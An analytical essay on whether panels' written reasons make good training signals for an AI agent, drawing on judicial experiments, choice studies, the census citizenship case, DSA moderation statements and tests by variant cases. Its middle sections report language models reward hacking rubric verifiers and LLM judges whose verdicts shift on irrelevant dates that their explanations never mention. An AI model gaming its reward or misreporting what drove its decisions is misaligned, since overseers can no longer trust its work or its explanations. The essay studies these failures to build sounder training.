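Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested the idea on Chinese judges attending a course in Hangzhou. In the case, a poor man was rushing his wife to hospital on a motorcycle because her waters had broken. He hit another man, who spent 56 days in hospital and lost a lot of income. The law favoured full compensation, which the driver could not easily afford, while sympathy favoured less. Every judge gave a verdict and written reasons online, but 44 decided first and explained on the next page, while 37 explained first.

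Of the judges who decided first, 14 (32%) ordered full compensation, compared with 24 (65%) of those who wrote their reasons first. With so few judges, the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percentage points. If three judges voted independently at the observed rates, a majority would order full compensation 24% of the time when they decided first and 72% of the time when they wrote first. An agent that learned from the majority rulings would therefore learn opposite policies from the two groups.

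The judges who decided first were also more confident, at 69% against 56%. Liu suspects that they used the reasons to talk themselves into a choice they had already made. Developers who collect explanations after raters choose should worry about this, because the raters would defend their choice and leave out their doubts.

It is less clear that the judges who wrote their reasons first decided better. Liu counts full compensation as the law-abiding answer, but he had asked the judges to decide whether a court should reduce the award for this driver. Someone who thinks the law should make an exception here would say that writing reasons led the judges to worse decisions.

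Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four preregistered experiments on the tension between a formal rule and fairness in a particular case. They note that earlier studies of judicial reason-giving examined biases, not the willingness to depart from a rule. The motorcycle case comes close, but both groups wrote reasons, so it compares two orders of writing rather than giving reasons with giving none.

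Katz and Zamir also ask how precedents carry over between hard cases, where rule and fairness conflict, and easy ones, where they don't. Suppose the panel normally refuses to release letters marked private, but makes an exception for a dying daughter. A curious cousin then asks for letters too. A bare "release" in the daughter's case might make the panel more lenient with the cousin, while a written reason might limit the exception to people who are dying. Or having to write a reason might stop the panel from making the exception at all, and the agent would then never learn of it. Either effect would change the verdicts the agent learns from, whether or not it used the reasons.

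### A bribe that should not count

Liu's second set of experiments is better evidence of improvement, because it used a fact that plainly should not affect the verdict. Three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men died. The 145 judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or gone too far and committed manslaughter. Some also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, which another trial would deal with. Some judges decided at once, some wrote brief reasons first, and some had to wait one minute before they could decide.

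| Procedure | Judges | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, no bribe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 51 | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 53 | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 41 | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons removed about three quarters of the extra punishment for the bribe. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the difference between the first two gaps was significant only at the 10% level and the effect of waiting fell just short of that. Waiting barely changed the bribe's effect on convictions. Judges who knew of the bribe convicted more often by 15 percentage points when they decided at once and by 14 after the pause, though neither difference was statistically significant in groups this small.

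Liu then checked whether writing reduces every difference between cases. The same judges sentenced a worker who had stolen from his colleagues, and some learned that he had recently served ten months for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added 1.05 years to the sentence when judges decided at once, 1.01 when they wrote first and 0.85 after the pause. So writing reduced the effect of the bribe but barely changed the effect of a legally relevant fact, which is what an agent's designer would want.

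It isn't clear that the reasons themselves produced the benefit. Judges took 206 seconds on average to decide the robbery case at once, 284 with the pause and 322 with the writing, and the two slower groups gave nearly identical sentences. In another of Liu's experiments, answering a difficult and irrelevant question about a legal definition made judges less impulsive in the case that followed. Most of the benefit may come from slowing down. If a developer only wants steadier verdicts, a compulsory one-minute pause takes less effort than writing reasons, but it gives the agent no reasons to follow.

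The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias* (Liu 2018), adds that the bias grew stronger when judges delegated the reasons, much as many judges leave opinions to their law clerks. Panelists with a chatbot will be tempted to click a verdict first and let the chatbot draft the explanation. That would probably lose the benefit of giving reasons, and it might make the verdicts worse than clicking alone.

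These results also affect how to interpret the war crimes appeal. Spamann and Klöhn had their American judges write reasons after the verdict, and Liu notes that the judges could not then revise it. The 45-point gap between the two defendants might have been smaller if the judges had written first.

But having to write reasons does not always restrain a judge who is leaning one way. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019), also a study of serving Chinese judges, examined how they justify decisions influenced by an improper fact. The judges interpreted legal concepts strategically, finessed whether a law applied, found or denied causation and foreseeability, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

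Applying a factor inconsistently may harm an agent more than leaving out a reason. Suppose the panel dislikes one daughter and finds that a passing mention "exposes" a neighbour, then likes the next daughter and finds that a similar mention does not. Both opinions cite the right factor, but the agent learns a meaning of "expose" that depends on whom the panel likes. The formal models of precedent will not detect this.

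### Jam, courses and posters

Liu's judges could check their instincts against a body of law. People deciding what they like have no such check, and giving reasons can make their judgments worse. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports the best-known experiment, which the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes in detail. Forty-nine students each tasted five strawberry jams. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The rankings of the students who wrote about the jams correlated with experts' rankings at only 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

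Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons can focus attention on the wrong criteria. A taster who has to write something may settle on chunkiness, because there is a word for it, and then rate the jam on that. They found a similar effect when 243 students chose university courses. Some of the students were asked to evaluate every attribute of every course, and their choices also moved away from expert opinion, apparently because weighing many attributes makes the options look more alike. A form that asks panelists to score twelve factors before they rule could blur their judgment in the same way.

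There are fair objections to the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they were partly writing from memory. Five students in an early version gave their reasons after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but that is too small a group to support a conclusion. An expert's ranking is also a strange standard for what a student enjoys.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, answered the last objection by having people judge their own choices. They showed 43 women students five posters: two paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters. Twenty-two of the women first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then chose one to take home, unobserved. Of the women who had written reasons, 14 of 22 took a painting, compared with 20 of the 21 who had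 written nothing about the posters. When a researcher telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had written reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others.

The study is small, and its measure of satisfaction combined very different things, such as whether the poster was on the wall and how much money the woman would sell it back for. Still, it bears directly on faithful extension, which depends on what people would endorse after careful thought. The women who wrote reasons had thought about the posters more explicitly than the other women, but a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choices. Wilson and colleagues think that the features that were easy to put into words came to matter less and the women's original tastes returned.

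Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from this effect. In an earlier study of political attitudes by some of the same researchers, people who knew little about politics changed their views after analysing their reasons. Knowledgeable people did not, because the reasons that came to mind agreed with what they already felt. Expert jam tasters likewise have a vocabulary for describing jam that the students lacked.

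The evidence is poor for the lesson that popular accounts draw from the jam study, that too much thinking is bad. A related theory held that people choose better after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberating. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions under which this would replicate and reported further failures. An experiment with almost 400 people, described in The MIT Press Reader, also found no advantage for distraction. But these studies compared distraction with deliberation, so they don't test the narrower claim about writing reasons, which rests largely on small studies by Wilson and his collaborators.

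### Who will read the reasons

The women in the poster study didn't expect anyone to read their written reasons, since the experimenter dropped them in a bin. People who do expect to explain themselves may choose whatever is easiest to explain. Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 that people choosing between products tend to favour a middle option, such as the medium-priced camera of three, and that this tendency was often stronger when they expected to justify the choice to others. A compromise is easy to defend, so if the panel can refuse the daughter, release everything, or release the letters with names blacked out, having to justify its decision may push it towards the third option. That could be the wisest choice, or only the safest one for the panel.

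Accountability can also help. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, having to give reasons reduced the influence of irrelevant emotions, which the researchers attributed to a stronger sense of accountability. In a review a year later, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer for their decision. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and be interested in how they decide rather than which outcome they reach. It also helps if they don't know the audience's view. People who know it tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to dig in.

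Ordinary annotation work rarely meets these conditions. A crowdworker often has a good idea of what the company wants, and reviewers may only check whether she agreed with other workers. She can then end up using her reasons to argue for the expected answer.

Anonymous publicity may have no effect on judges. Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions without names attached, and found no detectable effect among the 52 judges who finished the experiment. He suggests that either the message was too weak or anonymous publicity doesn't work, but his data can't show which.

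### What the panel should record, and when

Writing the reasons first seems to help when the panel knows which facts should not count, as it did with the bribe. A rude note from the daughter is such a fact if the panel agrees that manners are irrelevant. But writing first could distort a ruling that depends on something people perceive but struggle to describe. A panelist who has read the letters may sense that the father would have wanted his daughter to see them. She can't point to a sentence that proves it, but she can easily write "He marked them private", and she may then refuse because she has written it. Annotators who compare two poems are much like the jam tasters, while those who check a medical answer for errors are closer to the judges.

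Liu argues that judging is an analytical task, so the problems found in the jam and poster studies don't apply to courts. This is probably true of much of a court's work, but it is less convincing for hard cases, which are sometimes hard because the considerations are difficult to put into words.

An agent that extends rulings by their stated reasons needs those reasons to fit the verdicts. The fit should be better if the panel writes its reasons before settling on a verdict, because the reasons then have a chance to shape it. If the panel locks in its verdict first, the agent gets the panelists' unexamined judgment and reasons written to defend it. The jam tasters' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, even though both had moved away from the experts.

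Each panelist could also enter a private provisional verdict, write her reasons, and then enter a final verdict, which may differ. The form should also ask for the strongest consideration on the other side. In one experiment that Liu cites, car experts were less swayed by an anchoring figure when they had first talked through opposing reasons. From the answers, the agent would also learn which opposing factors the panel had weighed, information the reason model requires.

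Giving a provisional verdict may commit people to it, as it may have done to the confident judges in the motorcycle case. The panel can test for this by skipping the provisional verdict in a random half of its cases and comparing the final verdicts in the two halves. When a panelist's provisional and final verdicts differ, the panel can put the case to her again a month later, as in the poster study, without showing her either answer. If she usually sides with her final verdict on requests with rude notes, but with her provisional one on requests that depend on what the father would have wanted, the agent should learn from her final verdicts in the first kind of case and her provisional verdicts in the second.

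An experiment that trains two agents on the same rulings, one with the reasons and one without, would not show how having to give reasons changes the verdicts, because both agents would learn from verdicts that the panel reached while it had to write reasons. To measure that effect, a separate, randomly selected group of panelists would have to rule on the same requests by clicking a verdict, without writing reasons.

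## When stated reasons become a second proxy

Writing reasons first may bring the panel's opinions closer to its verdicts, but an opinion is still a proxy for what the panel wants. The main objection to training an agent on opinions rests on this. The agent should decide new cases as the panel would after careful thought, but a stated reason expresses only part of that judgment, in a form the panel is willing to publish. An agent optimized to satisfy the stated reasons will depart from the panel's judgment wherever the two differ, as an agent optimized against a reward model does. Asking for reasons would then only add a second proxy to the first.

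The argument assumes that the panel's considered judgment exists apart from its published opinions. On Schauer's account of commitment, this is only partly true. Once the panel has written that it protects people exposed by letters, and those people rely on it, the panel has a further reason to refuse next time, whatever its original motive. The gap between its stated reasons and its judgment shrinks as it keeps to its opinions. The gap doesn't shrink for a crowdworker, because nobody holds her to her reasons.

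The argument also assumes that optimization pushes the agent toward cases where satisfying the stated reason differs from doing what the panel wants, and this depends on how much freedom the agent has. If the agent can only release or refuse, it goes wrong only on requests where the reason favors the wrong choice. If it writes its own replies, training can search a huge number of wordings for ones that satisfy the reason and neglect everything else the panel cares about.

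Even where both assumptions hold, two flawed proxies can be better than one. Suppose the panel's click and the decision its reason implies are each wrong 20% of the time, independently. They agree in 68% of cases, and are wrong in about 6% of those. But if panelists write their reasons to defend their clicks, the two always agree and are wrong 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues' machine-written justifications have this defect, because the model saw the label before writing them.

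### How reliable a reason has to be

Suppose that exactly one of the two facts against release, the father's mark and the exposure, decided the panel's refusal, and that the other is a confound. The verdict leaves the agent at 50% for each. Suppose also that the panel names the true ground in 70% of its opinions and the confound in 10%, and writes something unhelpful in the rest. If it writes "They expose a living third party", Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the exposure a probability of

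$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.875$$

How far a stated reason moves the agent depends only on the ratio between how often the panel names the true ground and how often it names the confound. A panel that named the true ground in 14% of its opinions and the confound in 2% would move the agent as far, whenever it named either, as any other panel with the same 7-to-1 ratio. Reasons can therefore be useful even if most of them name neither.

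With rates of 30% and 50%, the same sentence lowers the probability that the exposure is the true ground to 37.5%, and ten opinions in a row that name the exposure lower it to 0.6%. An agent that knew these rates could still learn from those ten opinions that the father's mark was almost certainly the true ground. On average, though, ten opinions from this panel name the true ground three times and the confound five times. An agent that trusts the panel too much, and assumes rates of 70% and 10%, would then give the true ground a probability of 2%, and further opinions would make the error worse.

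A panel with rates of 30% and 50% would be odd, because its members would cite the exposure more often when it hadn't moved them than when it had. One-sided misreporting is easier to imagine. Panelists might cite the exposure 90% of the time when it moved them, and 80% of the time when the daughter's rude note did, because the exposure sounds like a better reason. A citation of the exposure then raises the probability that it moved the panelist from 50% to only 53%. An agent that knows these rates learns almost nothing from the citation, while an agent that trusts stated reasons soon becomes sure that the exposure moved the panel. An agent can't tell from the opinions alone which kind of panel wrote them, and the studies of judges and shoppers don't supply these rates for any working panel.

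### What one wrong reason settles

The formal model of precedent shows how far a mistake in a stated reason can spread. In the earlier example of a refusal with six factors on the winning side, a reason that cites one factor settles 32 of the 64 combinations, and the bare verdict settles one. Suppose the panel, on reflection, would refuse exactly when one particular factor is present, but its opinion cites a different one. All 32 combinations contain the cited factor, but only 16 also contain the one the panel would act on. In the other 16, the agent must refuse requests that the panel would grant.

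| What the agent receives | Settled correctly | Settled wrongly | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 1 | 0 | 63 |
| Reason citing the true ground | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Reason citing the confound | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Reason with an 87.5% chance of being right (average) | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Reason with a 37.5% chance of being right (average) | 22 | 10 | 32 |

If the combinations are equally common, the 87.5% reason adds 29 correct decisions and two wrong ones to those the verdict settles. It is worth using unless the harm from a wrong decision is more than 14.5 times the benefit of the panel time a correct one saves. At 37.5%, the limit is 2.1 times. A wrong refusal may do little harm, since the daughter can complain and the panel can reverse it. An opinion that explains a release is riskier, because nobody can undo a release.

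In ordinary cases, confounds usually occur alongside the true ground, so the 16 bad combinations may be rare at first. But applicants can read opinions too. A nephew who knows that the agent looks for exposure can ask only for letters that leave out the woman's name, even though their dates and places identify her. He would have learned less from a bare refusal.

### Criteria that a model learns to satisfy

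The clearest evidence on optimization comes from rubrics, which work like reasons stated in advance. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a question, each with a weight. A second language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share becomes the reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under such a formula, meeting some criteria can make up for failing others. Suppose the panel's rubric gives four points for protecting the third party and two each for acknowledging the daughter's loss, explaining the decision and telling her how to appeal. A curt refusal scores 0.4, while a kind, clear letter that names the third party scores 0.6. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's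 credit only if it meets every criterion in that group.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured the effects of long training on rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using a weak verifier in some runs and a strong one in others. Three more capable models then checked the credits that each verifier had given. With the weak verifier, the share of newly earned credits that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

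The verifiers made three kinds of mistake, each in roughly a third of the rejected cases. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims the answer only implied, or accepted something on the same general topic. Verifiers could make all of these mistakes when checking answers against the panel's reason. For example, a model could earn credit for "protects the third party" by mentioning that third parties deserve protection.

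The rubric remained a poor guide to overall quality even with a better verifier. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, judges who had the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

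Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the criteria covered. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, and under 9% went to checking correctness or penalizing faults. People can list what a good medical answer should mention far more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Opinions have the same bias. When the panel explains a refusal, it names the reasons that counted, and it would never think to add that the reply shouldn't invent a privacy law.

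The experiment is limited evidence about human reasons because all the judges were language models, each setting had one training run, and an automated process wrote the criteria. However, HealthBench, a medical test whose criteria doctors wrote, has a similar but smaller imbalance, and answers to its questions showed the same pattern. The strong verifier also more than halved the loss of overall quality, so accurate checking helps.

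*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training. It measures success mainly by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge on the same criteria, which cannot reveal a consideration missing from the rubric. In the medical experiment, only the judges without the rubric detected what it had left out. So although bare verdicts carry little information, they can be used to check whether a list of reasons is missing something.

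### Judges that leave out what swayed them

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, often with a short explanation for each verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reported that false labels on the answers could sway such judges. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models. They gave each judge 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts, and attached invented details, such as a date or the author's education, to each pair. Swapping the details between two answers changed nothing else, so any change in the verdict came from the details.

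When the researchers dated one factual answer 1950 and the other 2025, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often if it had the later date. None of its explanations mentioned the date. For creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points and never mentioned the date either. Gemma and Qwen cited the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations of factual verdicts, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

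These are older models, and newer ones may do better. The format may also have encouraged the omission, because it asked for the answer before the reason, the order that made Liu's judges more confident and less inclined to follow the law. Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried the reverse order on 1,000 summaries. The judge had to commit to its evidence first, then score, then rank, and its rankings changed much less when irrelevant cues changed.

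An agent that learned from such a judge's verdicts would learn to favor recent dates. The judge's explanations would be a better guide in this case, even though they misreport the cause of the verdicts, because they give a respectable account of quality and nobody wants the date to count. The war crimes appeal raised the same possibility about human judges.

### A contrived reason

People can also shape their reasons to pass a review. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The question would have reduced the number of people whose citizenship the Census Bureau had to estimate from about 35 million to 13.8 million. Taken by itself, Ross's explanation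 satisfied the Court, which called the choice "reasonable and reasonably explained".

The Court then compared the explanation with the history of the decision. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross had begun working to reinstate the question a week into his tenure, with no concern for voting rights. His staff had tried to get other agencies to request it before they turned to the voting rights rationale. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived", as Courthouse News reports.

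An agent that had learned from the explanation would have concluded that the department collects sensitive data when another agency needs it to enforce civil rights law. Reading the explanation more closely would not have helped, because its logic was sound. The Court detected the problem from emails, memos and dates. An annotation form that records only the final verdict and reason omits the equivalent evidence, such as the panelists' drafts and the order in which they considered the grounds.

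Because departments know that judges will look for a rational explanation, the requirement to give reasons also created an incentive to invent one, whatever the department's actual aim. Roberts answered that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", as quoted in NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* reports his fear that opponents of future decisions would make full use of the new approach. He had a point, since most decisions have several motives and an opponent can nearly always find one that the official left out. The Court accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons besides the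 one it gives.

### Reasons that fit every case

A reason can be true and still give an agent no basis for extending the judgment behind it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to send users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) quotes it. The statement must include the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it. Platforms also file their statements in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which in early September 2026 showed about 3.8 billion for the previous six months, or some 21 million a day.

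*Automated Transparency* (2024) examined the early filings. Google Shopping used the same text for the facts of the decision in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used one sentence in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram had only two entries between them, stating that the content or the account violated the terms of use. The form allowed thousands of characters. AliExpress, however, sometimes gave specific explanations, for example that a seller had selected the wrong brand name for a product.

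If a platform writes the same sentence whatever the true ground, that sentence is equally likely under every ground, so the agent in the earlier calculation stays at 50%. "This content was determined to violate terms of use" only repeats the verdict. The German civil rights group GFF argues in a complaint about YouTube that standardized replies of this kind don't satisfy the law.

The design of the form can encourage the habit. For each decision, platforms must pick one of seventeen categories, including "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that content breaking a platform's rule on, say, nudity or unsafe goods also breaks its terms. Both categories are therefore accurate, and nothing obliges the platform to choose the more informative one. The catch-all was the most reported category in the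 Commission's figures. If the panel's form offered "privacy concerns" as an option, it would cover both the father's mark and the exposure, and tired panelists would tend to tick it.

Some entries look inaccurate, not just vague. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) recall in *Trading nuance for scale?* that X reported only manual moderation in its statements of reasons, while its transparency reports acknowledged automated tools. Researchers found the discrepancy because they could compare two accounts of the same decisions.

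Platforms differ from panels in important ways. Automated systems made 43% of the recent decisions without human involvement, and when a classifier scores a post, there may be no better reason to report. Platforms also have an incentive to write cautiously, because regulators and possible litigants may read their reasons. But a company that asked millions of annotators for reasons, and checked only that they had entered some text, would probably collect much the same sentences.

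### Changing one fact at a time

All these failures are hard to see in a single opinion but easier to see in a set of cases, because a reason implies verdicts on cases that differ slightly from the first. If exposure was enough for the refusal, as the panel's opinion implies, the panel should also refuse when the father never marked the letters. The panel's case had f1, g1 and g2, so the agent can prepare one variant without g1 and another without g2, and put both to the panel.

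| What decided the refusal | Unmarked letters that expose someone | Marked letters that expose nobody |
|---|---|---|
| The exposure alone | Refuse | Release |
| The mark alone | Release | Refuse |
| Either one is enough | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only both together | Release | Release |

Two clicks, one on each variant, distinguish the four explanations. If the panel releases the unmarked letters in the first variant, the stated reason fails. The second variant tests whether exposure was the only ground for refusal, which the panel never claimed.

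Because panelists make mistakes, one verdict may not settle the matter. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 87.5% chance that the true ground was the exposure rather than the mark, and a verdict on a variant reflects the true ground nine times in ten. If the panel releases one set of unmarked letters, the probability that exposure was the ground drops to 44%. If it releases a second set in a similar request, the probability drops to 8%. So two contrary verdicts can outweigh an opinion from a fairly reliable panel.

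The opinion adds almost nothing to the clicks when there are two factors, but six factors give 63 variants of the original case, and the opinion indicates which to try first. It can also mention a fact missing from the agent's list, which the test cannot reveal. If the panel wrote about exposure but the rude note moved it, both variants would still contain the note, and the panel might refuse both. The agent would then wrongly conclude that either the mark or the exposure was enough for a refusal.

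The agent should have different panelists decide each version, as in the experiment with Horvat and Vuković, because panelists who see a variant next to the original may stick to their own opinion just to be consistent. Removing one fact can also change others, since letters that expose nobody would differ in other ways too. If developers train the agent on the verdicts from the variants, they need to keep some variants out of training, or the test becomes another target to optimize for.

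### Hypotheticals and weights

Appeal judges use this test on lawyers. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the US government defended a law that stopped a corporation from using its general funds to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton shortly before an election. In March 2009, Justice Alito asked whether the government's reasoning would also cover a book. The government's lawyer answered that Congress could bar a corporation from paying for such a book out of those funds. At a second hearing in September, the government said its answer had changed. Changing one fact, the medium, had exposed a consequence that the government didn't want to defend. The government lost the case in 2010.

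A hypothetical of this kind tests whether people accept the consequences of a reason, not whether the reason led to their judgment. Acceptance may matter more for extending their judgment faithfully, provided that they answer with care and don't just defend their position under pressure.

Psychologists have tested the other point by comparing the weights people say they give to different facts with the weights their decisions imply. A researcher shows a judge many cases, records the decisions, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce them. The judge then divides 100 points among the facts according to how much she thinks each one mattered. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971 and found that people overestimate how much they rely on minor facts and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones.

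Suppose Ana says she assigns 40 points to exposure of a third party, 30 to the father's mark, 20 to the estate having no need of the letters, and 10 to the applicant not being next of kin, and that she refuses when the total passes 50. Weights of 70, 20, 5 and 5 fit her decisions better. A daughter asks for unmarked letters that she needs for the estate but that would expose a third party. Her request scores 40 under the stated weights and 70 under the fitted ones, so an agent that had learned the stated weights would release letters that Ana would withhold, exposing the third party.

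*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, a study from the 1970s, found that regression reproduced people's judgments more accurately than their own stated weights did. Regression and stated weights agreed closely for people who said they essentially added up the facts, but diverged more for people who said the importance of one fact depended on another. A panel's description of its own reasoning may therefore be quite accurate if it simply adds up the facts, but may need more testing if it relies on exceptions and interactions.

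Reproducing judgments is still a weaker goal than faithful extension, as the war crimes appeal showed.

### Testing explanations of AI behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the test by variant cases to AI models on a large scale. It introduces CHIVE, a system in which one model reads another's responses, flags something unexpected, and looks for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, a model had made a coding error, apparently because some parameter names were misleading. If this explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

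Each investigation includes 5 to 15 such experiments, which measure how often the behaviour occurs in 30 fresh responses to each edited prompt. The researchers score predictions only against these measurements, not against the written explanations, because many of the explanations probably leave out important details or are partly wrong. Predictors given tools that read the target model's internal activity did no better than predictors that only read the transcript.

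Training on the results was more successful. Models that learned to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour also improved on kinds of test they had not trained on. Training them to write open explanations gave weaker and mixed results. The same might hold for panelists, though we can't infer that from language models. An easy test would be to ask Ana on the form both why she refused and whether she would still have refused if the father hadn't marked the letters, then have another group of panelists decide the case with unmarked letters.

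Models are much easier to test than people because a researcher can give a model the same request thirty times without the model remembering earlier attempts. The method also works on automated judges. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes deleting the passage that supposedly earned an answer its credit, then having the judge grade the answer again. The judge sometimes still gave the credit, so the credit cannot have depended on that passage.

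### Three policies for a conflict

Tests on variants will turn up conflicts. Suppose the panel refused the first daughter because of the exposure, and a month later, without giving a reason, released unmarked letters that exposed someone else. A third daughter now makes a similar request. The agent can follow the recent verdict, follow the published reason, or send the case back to the panel.

If the agent follows the verdict, it releases the letters. Training on preference labels works this way, because the labels alone set the reward. Following verdicts protects sound judgments that people can't explain, like Huckleberry Finn's decision not to turn in Jim. But it also copies every bias in the verdicts, and the second panel may have decided as it did just because it was tired.

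If the reason prevails, the agent refuses. The strict version of the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the reason this priority by training the model to explain each preference by the stated reason alone. Letting the reason prevail filters out influences that the panel would disown and gives families something to rely on. But it also makes every mistake in the opinion permanent, because no later verdict can count against it.

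The better choice depends on the probability *p* that the panel, on reflection, would stand by its reason, and on what each error costs. Suppose a wrong release costs 100, a wrong refusal costs 10 because the panel can reverse it, and a referral costs 2 in panel time. The expected costs are then:

| Policy | Expected cost | *p* = 90% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the verdict and release | 100*p* | 90 | 50 | 1 |
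| Follow the reason and refuse | 10(1 − *p*) | 1 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Return the case | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With these costs, the agent should return the case whenever *p* is between 2% and 80%. If the verdict had been a refusal and the reason had pointed to release, following the verdict would be the cautious choice. An agent that always favors verdicts over reasons, or the reverse, will therefore be reckless in some conflicts. The table assumes that the panel gets the returned case right. If the panel were wrong one time in ten, the third policy would cost more, but when *p* is 50% it would still be far better than releasing based on the verdict.

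According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the justices sent the census case back to the department in this way, by a five-to-four vote, because the evidence didn't match the department's explanation. The government soon dropped the citizenship question. But a decision-maker can also come back with a better-written pretext, so the agent would have to test the new reason on a variant of the case too.

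Some training methods, such as RIGHTDIFF, delete the examples that contain conflicts. This is sensible if most conflicts come from careless labels or a poor teacher, but it also removes the examples most likely to show that the listed reasons are incomplete.

A returned case should go first to panelists who haven't seen either ruling, so that they have no earlier decision to defend. The original panel can then compare the new decision with its opinion and its later verdict. It might overturn the verdict, withdraw the reason, or add an exception, for example that exposure doesn't matter when the person has already published the same facts. Each outcome gives the agent a rule it can test on further variants.

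The panel's time limits how many requests the agent can serve. If one request in twenty produces a conflict and the panel can hear 50 cases a week, a queue forms above about 1,000 requests a week. The letters should stay closed while a case waits, because a delay harms the daughter much less than a mistaken release would harm the person the letters expose.
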